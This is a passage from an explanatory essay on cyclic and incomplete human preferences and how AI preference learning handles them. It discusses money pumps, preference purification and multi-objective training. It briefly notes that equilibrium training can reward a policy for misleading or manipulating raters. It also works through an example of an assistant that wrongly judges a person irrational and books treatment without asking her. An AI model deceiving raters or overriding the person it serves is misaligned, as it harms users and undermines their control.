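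The best version improved on Bradley–Terry by 7.4 percentage points on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when using a 2-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Zhang and colleagues also used their preference models to train a language model, and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. In one setting, their model won 48 per cent of the comparisons, while a model trained with Bradley–Terry scores won 44 per cent. But their model's answers were a fifth longer, and after a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers, the figures were 38 and 42 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model had the higher corrected win rate in the last round of all four settings, so length may explain much of the apparent gain.

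*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on these models and connects their formula to an older generalisation of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility that allows cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the transitive part of preferences from the cyclical part.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, describes what such an equilibrium guarantees. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy in the class the developers consider. With the penalty, another policy can win more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy if it departs further from the original model.

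The guarantee holds only if the opponent adapts. Cai and colleagues contrast this approach with IPO, an earlier method that trains against one fixed policy. If that policy always gave A in the 70 per cent cycle, the best response would be to always give C, which loses to B 70 per cent of the time. Later methods, such as INPO and COMAL, are designed to find the equilibrium, and have proofs that the final policy approaches it.

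A policy can win comparisons without serving people well. Training toward the equilibrium rewards a policy for misleading raters or changing their preferences if that helps it win.

The equilibrium also does not always divide answers fairly between people who disagree. Munos and colleagues argue that it can reflect the diversity of preferences better than RLHF. In their example, three types of people each care about a different pair of answers, and their pooled preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers 34, 34 and 32 per cent of the time, while maximising a fitted score selects a single answer. But this result depends on the cycle. If there are only two answers and 60 per cent of people always prefer the first, the equilibrium gives the first every time, and the other 40 per cent never get the answer they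 prefer.

### Conflicts that the data don't record

Comparisons can also conflict because they leave out something that affected the choice. Suppose that Ruth rates dinner suggestions. On 60 per cent of evenings she thinks about pleasure and on the rest about her health, but the assistant's data don't record which:

| | Pleasure evenings (60%) | Health evenings (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Burger | Fish |
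| **Second** | Fish | Plain rice |
| **Third** | Plain rice | Burger |

She prefers the burger to each of the other dishes 60 per cent of the time. But fish always beats rice, so it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average, and a reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison puts fish first. If the data had no comparisons with rice, the model would put the burger first.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such unrecorded differences hidden context. They prove that a single reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to ranking answers by average win rate. This follows from Munos and colleagues' analysis, because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate.

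The Borda count isn't clearly worse than the equilibrium of Munos and colleagues' game. It picks fish, which is never Ruth's last choice, while under the equilibrium she would get a burger every evening. But neither method accounts for how strongly she feels, and her comparisons could be the same even if burgers made her ill on health evenings.

Hidden context can also include differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even when talking to students who need it.

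One remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version estimates an average and a variance, and another estimates the probability of each of several score levels. Both use ordinary comparisons, without labels for the context. A wide distribution is a sign that an answer is good by one standard and bad by another.

They tested this on data from Anthropic that compared some answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. An answer that helps a user do something dangerous may be good for helpfulness but is bad for harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the reward model was less likely to score harmful answers higher than harmless ones when answers were judged by the low end of their score distributions instead of the average. In Ruth's case, the method could show that her preferences about the burger conflict,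 but it couldn't tell which kind of evening it is.

### Training on several values at once

If developers know which values conflict, they can train a separate reward model for each. They still have to decide how much each should count, and weights are hard to choose because their effects are hard to foresee. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, let the user set a target for the average score on each value instead. Their method looks for the smallest change to the original model that meets every target. If p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, and r₁ and r₂ are the scores for two values, the new probability is proportional to

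p₀(y) × exp(λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y))

The method calculates the weights λ₁ and λ₂ before any training, using a sample of the original model's answers. If no weights meet the targets, the targets are impossible, and the method can provide alternatives.

Suppose an assistant suggests Ruth's three weekends equally often. The first scores 10 for her family and 0 for her own life, the second scores 0 and 10, and the split weekend scores 4 on each. Both scores then average 4.67. Raising both averages to 4.9 requires a weight of about 0.75 on each score, and the assistant then suggests each of the first two weekends 45 per cent of the time and the split weekend 10 per cent. No weights could raise both averages above 5.

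Wang and colleagues prove that weighted sums of rewards can reach every combination of average scores on the Pareto front. As in Critch's result, this works because the model chooses at random. In Ruth's case, higher targets for both values made the compromise rarer, so a user who wants each answer balanced would need a different kind of target.

They also prove that training on one value after another gives the same result as training on all of them together, if developers repeat the cycle enough times. In one demonstration, they aimed to raise a Llama 2 model's scores for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness to the level that a fifth of its original answers exceeded. Reward models and a humour classifier supplied the scores.

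Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, treat the objectives themselves as players in a cooperative game. They argue that ordinary training can get stuck where one objective's gains cancel another's losses, although a better policy lies beyond a temporary loss. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, therefore reduces the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain. With two objectives, it multiplies the loss by

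m = 2 / (1 + exp(S/τ))

where S is the other objective's gain and τ controls how lenient the method is. Suppose τ is 1, and a word in an answer improves helpfulness by 2 and worsens harmlessness by 3. An equally weighted sum would discourage the word, because 2 − 3 = −1. The lenient method multiplies the loss by 0.24, so the total is about 1.3 and training encourages the word. With a gain of 2, it would tolerate any loss up to about 8.4.

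Tan and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that training settles at a point where little such gain remains. But the formula treats a reduction in safety like a reduction in any other objective. A developer who considers harmlessness a fixed requirement that can't be traded for other goals would have reason not to use it.

In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, another language model rated the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Pareto-Lenient Consensus had the highest average rating, 7.49, followed by a model trained on only one of the two objectives, at 7.13. The standard deviation of the ratings across answers was about 2.5.

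Some apparent conflicts between values may come from training rather than from the values themselves. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model on each value separately and record how its parameters change. Adding the changes for two values together can interfere with both and make the model worse on each. They add a penalty that keeps the sets of changes statistically independent, then try many weighted combinations and keep those that no other combination beats on every value. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods.

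In all three methods, the developers supply the list of values. The evaluations measured models' scores on values such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not whether anyone with conflicting values was happier with the result.

### Giving older comparisons less weight

If people's preferences change while developers collect data, old comparisons contradict new ones. In the kidney experiments, models trained on one session soon made more errors on the least stable participants. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The adapted method weights each comparison by γ to the power of its age, where γ is below 1, so older comparisons influence training less.

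For example, an assistant has ten months of comparisons from Ruth, with the same number each month. She chose rich recipes over light ones 80 per cent of the time in the first six months, and 20 per cent in the last four. Weighted equally, the comparisons give an overall preference for rich recipes of 56 per cent. Weighting older comparisons less, with γ = 0.7 per month, lowers the figure to 33 per cent, so the assistant suggests light ones. However, the weighted comparisons are only about as informative as 5.4 months of equally weighted ones, which wastes data if her preferences haven't changed.

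Son and colleagues tested the method on data with a simulated change in preferences. The method did better than those that ignored time, and about as well as them when preferences stayed the same. The test was designed so that the latest preferences were the correct ones.

When comparisons come from real people, giving recent ones more weight assumes that later preferences are better. That is reasonable if Ruth has thought about her health and changed her mind. But the kidney participants who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, and Bob's latest choices would lead the assistant to show him more conspiracy theories.

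The method also assumes that old preferences don't return. Suppose Ruth wants light meals on weekdays and rich ones at weekends. If γ is low enough, on Monday the assistant relies mostly on her weekend choices. Cai and colleagues describe a more general model that treats a person's values as a hidden, changing state the AI must estimate. Such a model could learn Ruth's weekly pattern, but its designer would still have to specify a utility function over her whole history, and so decide how much each state counts.

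## Whether inconsistency is an error

An assistant that gives less weight to Ruth's older choices treats them as poor evidence of what she wants. That is easy to defend if inconsistent choices are mistakes. The best-known argument that they are mistakes is that they can cost a person money for nothing in return.

### The money pump

In Ruth's first cycle, she prefers the hike to the restaurant, the restaurant to lunch at her parents' house, and the lunch to the hike. Suppose that a booking service charges $1 for each change of plan, and that Ruth finds each of these preferences worth the fee. She starts with the hike, and the service offers her three changes:

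| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hike | Parents' lunch | $1 |
| 2 | Parents' lunch | Restaurant | $2 |
| 3 | Restaurant | Hike | $3 |

Ruth now has the hike again and is $3 poorer. The service could repeat the three offers until her money ran out. Philosophers call this kind of argument a money pump, and Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published one in 1955.

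This Ruth is naive, because she judges each change without considering what she will do next. Suppose instead that she is sophisticated, and that the service stops making offers once she refuses one. She knows that she would pay to change from the restaurant to the hike, so accepting the second offer would end with her getting the hike for $3. She prefers lunch for $1, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

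Foresight doesn't help Ruth if the service makes three offers regardless of her answers, each time proposing the plan she prefers to her present one. She will accept the last offer whatever she did before. If she accepts all three, she gets the hike for $3. If she refuses one, she ends up a step further back in the cycle, with the restaurant for $2. The hike is worth the extra dollar to her, so she accepts every time. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump like this in 2000. If Ruth is resolute, she can escape the pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, but she then has to turn down changes she prefers at the time.

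Some inconsistencies don't expose a person to this kind of loss. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students priced a coffee mug. At the median, students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12, while those who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Someone with both valuations would pay at most $3.12 for a mug and sell it for no less than $7.12, so no trader could profit by selling her mugs and buying them back. She would only miss some trades she might have liked.

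### Letting people correct their own choices

A pump shows that a pattern of choice can be expensive, but not that the person would call it a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage did say this about a choice of his own. He considered two pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. One can describe all four as prizes for a ticket drawn from a hundred:

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
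|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

When Savage first saw the gambles, without the tickets, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes. On the other tickets, Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 the same as Gamble 2. His preferences therefore violated independence, an axiom of his own theory. After drawing up the tickets, he reversed his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 and wrote that he had corrected an error.

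In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would do the same. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, six rules of consistent choice, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Participants then chose between real lotteries selected to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

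On average, 85 per cent accepted each rule. Only about 10 per cent accepted reversed versions, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A", so participants weren't simply agreeing to everything. Accepting a rule didn't make them follow it, however. They broke the rules they had accepted 30 per cent of the time, and the rules they hadn't accepted 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. This is how they resolved the conflicts:

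| Rule | Conflicts | Left both | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu independence | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Same choice every time | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| A variant of independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Dominance (take the lottery with better chances throughout) | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
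| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, participants did both or made changes that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as choices that people themselves consider mistaken, but are cautious about the rest. Some participants may have left conflicts alone because they were tired. Participants left alone 31 per cent of their first conflicts with a rule and 40 per cent of their last, though this difference too could be due to chance.

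Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They objected that the original tests treated several answers from one person as independent and gave more weight to rules that more questions tested. With corrected tests, people changed their choices to fit a rule significantly more often than to fit its reverse for only two of the six rules, menu independence and transitivity. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, testing only menu independence. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. Half of the participants had also accepted the reversed rule, so many of them may not have understood the rules or paid much attention.

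Independence, the rule that made Savage change his mind, fares worse. Bayle and colleagues cite recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating it after reading Savage's argument. This could mean that people reject the rule, or that they don't see how it applies to complicated lotteries. The results for dominance support the second explanation. Hardly anyone would defend taking worse chances of every prize, and 90 per cent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted the rule, yet they left half of their violations unchanged. People may therefore keep a choice after seeing the conflict without endorsing it.

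*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that all experiments of this type involve some "education" or "preaching". The experiments also use small lotteries, which don't require anyone to weigh conflicting values, such as when a person must weigh her parents against her friends. They are therefore good evidence that people would like to correct some cycles and some menu effects in their choices, but weak evidence about conflicts of value.

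### Purifying preferences

Many welfare economists assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls recovering these preferences "preference purification". Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized nudges, measure a person's welfare by what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

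Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a numerical method for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky options. They fit a psychological model to the patient's answers. One number in the model measures how much more she minds losses than she likes gains. They then replace that number, and others they think reflect biases, with the values expected utility theory implies.

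For example, Ruth turns down a coin flip that would win her $150 or lose her $100. Suppose that the model fitted to her other choices counts every dollar lost as two dollars gained. The flip is then worth

½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25

so the model correctly predicts that she refuses. With the correction, losses count the same as gains:

½ × 150 − ½ × 100 = 25

The purified Ruth accepts the bet. Whether this respects her wishes depends on why she minds losses, but the model contains the same number whatever her reason. The correction helps her if she overlooked the size of the prize, but it removes something she cares about if losing $100 would upset her twice as much as winning $100 would please her.

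Infante and colleagues think that purification relies on a picture of the mind that psychology doesn't support. Purification treats a person as an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become actions. But no one has described the mental process that would give the inner agent such preferences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already complained that economists used psychology to explain irrational choices and left rational ones unexplained.

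The inner agent could be the reflective system 2 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of video watching. Infante and colleagues argue that reflection evolved later than automatic thought and mainly supports it. There is no obvious reason why reflection should be able to rank every option without help.

They make the point with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has perfect attention, memory, intelligence and self-control, and knows everything anyone has published. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But suppose nothing in this knowledge determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following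 it. If someone insisted that he rank cake and fruit once and for all, he would have to invent a ranking rather than report a preference Joe already had.

Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one. We can conclude that she would choose fruit if she were rational, without supposing that a perfectly rational part of her has already chosen it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

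Hausman's example is convincing because the woman's aims, her knowledge and her regret all support the same conclusion. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a transitive ranking requires Ruth to give up one of her preferences but doesn't determine which. She could repair her Sunday cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and the hike, the restaurant or the lunch would come first depending on which one she reversed.

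Under this objection, choices like Joe's, and perhaps the two prices for the mug, therefore do not count as errors, but many other choices still do. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more for the same electricity, since an outsider can rank the tariffs by price without guessing at anyone's values. A person who acts on a false belief about what cake does to her blood sugar makes a similar mistake.

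*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes two principles that economists use when they work out which preferences should count, starting from the preferences people act on. The first is that the preferences that count should not depend on context, and the second is consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that consumers' own judgement should decide. It is hard to follow both if Joe, fully informed, would still take whatever is at the front, because his own judgement would then depend on context.

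### Reasons that come from the menu

The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice can reasonably depend on what else is available. In one of his examples, a woman invited to tea by an acquaintance would rather go than stay at home. If he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home, because she would have learned something about him from the offer. In another, a guest takes an apple if there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one, for the same reason that Ruth leaves the last slice of cake.

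A finer description, such as "tea with someone who keeps cocaine", again lets a single utility function fit the choice. The difficulty is deciding how fine the descriptions should be. Michael Bacharach, an economist who studied how people frame decisions, held that decision theory can't determine which options are the same. Joe might prefer "the cake at the front" to "the fruit at the back" and also "the fruit at the front" to "the cake at the back". Described this way, his preferences don't conflict. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if a person could reasonably prefer one to the other. This makes it possible to test for inconsistency again, but whoever applies the test has to judge what is reasonable.

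Sen's reasons excuse menu effects when an extra option carries information or changes what an action means to other people. They don't fit the lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck used. In one set, participants could choose between these:

- a 20 per cent chance of $10
- a 40 per cent chance of $6
- a 20 per cent chance of $7

Some people prefer the $6 lottery when the $10 lottery is the only alternative, but switch to the $10 lottery when a third lottery, plainly worse than the $10 one, is added and makes it look better. The third lottery gives no information about the other two, and choosing any of them is equally polite. When participants' choices conflicted with menu independence, they usually revised the choices.

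### Values that reasoning doesn't rank

Ruth's missing preference between moving near her parents and staying in town may not be an error, because she may have no ranking of the two to get wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she is likely to be poor and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

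Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He thought that refusing certain comparisons can be part of valuing something, so that a person who would name a price for abandoning a friend doesn't understand friendship. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that many such options are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. On her view, a person choosing between such options can create a reason for one by committing herself to it. If the Ruth in our example commits herself to her parents and afterwards prefers to move, she hasn't discovered an earlier mistake or contradicted herself.

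Such a person also seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose Ruth has the cheaper flat near her parents. She doesn't rank it against staying in town, so she agrees to swap. She doesn't rank staying in town against the more expensive flat either, so she swaps again. She now has a flat that is worse than her first for both her family and her own life, even though nobody charged her for the swaps.

Ruth can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. If she has given up the cheaper flat, she may stay in town but may not take the more expensive one. As long as she can always keep what she has, this rule never forces her into a loss, and it doesn't require her to rank town against either flat. Elliott Thornley, who proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences, defends a rule of this kind. The drawback is that Ruth's choices depend on her past.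 Someone with the same preferences who had never held the cheaper flat could take the expensive one.

The rule would also stop the booking service after one change, because the restaurant is worse than the hike Ruth gave up. But even without a trader, if her preferences form a cycle and she can choose freely among all three Sundays, she will prefer another available plan to whichever she picks. If someone's preferences have gaps but no cycle, any finite set of options includes one that she doesn't consider worse than any of the others.

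Incomparability therefore excuses Ruth for choosing town one day and her parents the next, and for staying undecided when a flat becomes cheaper. It doesn't excuse her for choosing the expensive flat when the cheaper one is available. It doesn't excuse the customer with the confusing tariffs either, because that customer has only one value at stake.

### Limited thought

People also choose inconsistently because thinking takes time. Researchers who use resource-rational analysis judge a shortcut by how well it uses the time and attention a person has, instead of comparing it with what an unlimited mind would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several biases explained this way. Habits, for instance, let a person act without planning when she is short of time.

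Suppose Ruth values an hour at $20 and would need an hour to compare electricity tariffs. If the best tariff would save her $5 a year, she is right not to compare them. If it would save her $200, she is making a mistake, unless she had good reason to expect the smaller saving. The same reasoning can excuse her for ignoring one-point differences between Sunday plans, as long as no one exploits this. If a booking service charges her to switch from plan to plan until she is back at the first, she loses more than she saves by ignoring the differences.

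An AI need not copy a choice just because the person had a good reason to take a shortcut. Ruth chose as she did to save an hour, but an AI might compare the tariffs in a second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems assume people use their limited resources well, and give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. This narrows the possible explanations of behaviour. However, most such models still give a person one utility function and add a penalty for thinking, so they can explain a poor search for the best option but not why someone finds no option best.

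### Changes of mind that improve someone's values

Ruth's choices over twenty years may differ because she has learned something about what matters. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of societies that once accepted slavery and later rejected it. A list of preferences before and after would show that the ranking had changed, but not the reasons that make the change progress. The researchers want models that distinguish changes a person would endorse after further reflection from those caused by pressure, manipulation or drift.

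Suppose Ruth stops her Sunday visits to her parents because she realises she had been going because she feared her father's disapproval. She can say what was wrong with her earlier view, and it would be perverse to average her old and new preferences for the sake of consistency. Now suppose she stops because her phone keeps her at home. In that case she can't say what was wrong with her earlier view, and she might be dismayed to learn how the change happened.

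The idea of growth doesn't help with preferences that keep reversing. If Ruth decides every Sunday to swim and every Friday to stay in bed, she is not learning something each Friday and forgetting it by Sunday. Endorsement is also an imperfect test of growth. Bob might keep endorsing his conversion however long he reflected, because he would be reflecting with his new beliefs.

### If nothing counted as an error

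Together, these objections offer some excuse for almost any inconsistency, but someone who accepted every excuse would have no grounds for objecting to addiction or manipulation. Edelman and colleagues criticize ordinary models of preference for mixing values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, because all of these affect what people choose. A company whose platform traps someone in hours of scrolling can then claim to be giving her what she wants. If Ruth puts her career before her friends, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her employer.

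The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a middle position, which Infante and colleagues describe. It separates the objects a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation, such as the order of dishes on a counter, that may affect her choice but shouldn't affect what is good for her. A planner respects her preference between two objects if it stays the same under all such conditions, and otherwise leaves open which is better for her.

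An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen gives a suitable case. They asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they decided in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, whatever the time of delivery. Suppose that Ruth took part and chose as follows:

| Pair | Choice after lunch | Choice in late afternoon | What the planner may conclude |
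|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or crackers | Apple | Apple | The apple is better |
| Apple or chocolate | Apple | Chocolate | Nothing |
| Crackers or chocolate | Crackers | Chocolate | Nothing |

The criterion settles one pair out of three, and adding further conditions can only remove conclusions. If Ruth once picked the crackers because they were nearer, the planner could conclude nothing. The criterion makes no allowance for slips, so one exception would disqualify a preference she had acted on a thousand times. Nearly everyone in Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study made at least one such exception.

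Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that a person made when something impaired her attention, her understanding or her ability to carry out her plans. If the planner discards the late-afternoon choices because hunger impaired Ruth's judgement, her ranking becomes apple, crackers, chocolate. But if she will be hungry when the snack arrives, one could argue that she judged worse after lunch, when she had forgotten what hunger is like. Discarding the after-lunch choices instead gives chocolate, apple, crackers. The criterion is cautious when it discards nothing, but once it discards some choices, the result depends mostly on a judgement about when Ruth was thinking clearly.

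### What an AI should do with an inconsistent person

An AI that mistakes a hard choice for a flaw in reasoning may stop asking. Suppose that an assistant can book a course of treatment for Ruth. It believes that this has a 70 per cent chance of being good for her, worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, worth −10. Booking without asking is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If the assistant asks, Ruth can accept or refuse, and a refusal is worth 0. If she judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

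0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

The assistant should ask as long as e is below 0.3. Suppose it estimates e from her past choices, many of which were between options she couldn't rank. She chose differently on different days, and the assistant counts that variation as error. If its estimate reaches 0.35, asking is worth only 3.5, so it books the treatment without asking her, even if she is an excellent judge of this particular question.

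*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* similarly argues that an AI has less reason to leave decisions to someone if it is too sure of what she wants and believes she is irrational. The paper concludes that an AI has to represent both its own uncertainty and the gaps in a person's preferences. If Ruth's preferences have a real gap between two options, neither choice is a mistake, so overruling her can't correct one.

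Stuart Armstrong, who had helped to prove that behaviour alone can't separate values from flaws, later proposed that an AI should use people's preferences about their own preferences. Under his 2019 research agenda, an AI would collect the many partial preferences that occur in a person's thinking and combine them into one utility function. When these preferences conflict, the person's views about which ones should count would help decide between them. Suppose Ruth's desire for cake has a strength of 6 and her concern for her health a strength of 5. If she wishes the desire for cake had half its influence, the AI counts it as 3 and gives priority to her health.

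Judging a person's wants by her preferences about them uses her own standards, and would count many addictions as errors. But it also defers to whatever produced those standards. A woman with anorexia may wish that she wanted food even less, and an AI that followed this wish would worsen her illness. Edelman and colleagues argue more generally that preferences about preferences, like purified preferences and lists of ancillary conditions, must be supplemented with ideas about human flourishing that the preferences themselves don't contain.

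Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides, perhaps with some comparisons unresolved. They also propose that an AI working for her should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate, rather than simply maximise an estimate of her preferences. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other.

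Under such standards, an assistant might switch Ruth to a cheaper electricity tariff if she had asked it to manage her bills. If she asked where to live, it might explain what each option would mean for her parents and her friends, without claiming that a score had settled the question. The standards don't resolve the hard cases, because people who disagree about whether an assistant should order fast food for someone who once asked it to refuse will also disagree about what a good assistant does.

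Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to have "thick" models of value, which record what a value consists of and how it supports other values. An assistant with such a model might learn that when Ruth asks about health, she means having the energy to swim and travel rather than living as long as possible. It could then recognize that a diet that left her exhausted wouldn't give her the health she wants, even if it improved her blood sugar. Edelman and colleagues argue that written principles alone don't provide this structure. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur among themselves.

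Proponents of thick models concede that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They want the models to separate values from cravings and fads partly by whether most people would recognise something as a legitimate value. That test would help with compulsive scrolling, which few people defend, but it could fail someone whose deepest commitment looks to most people like a craving or a fad.
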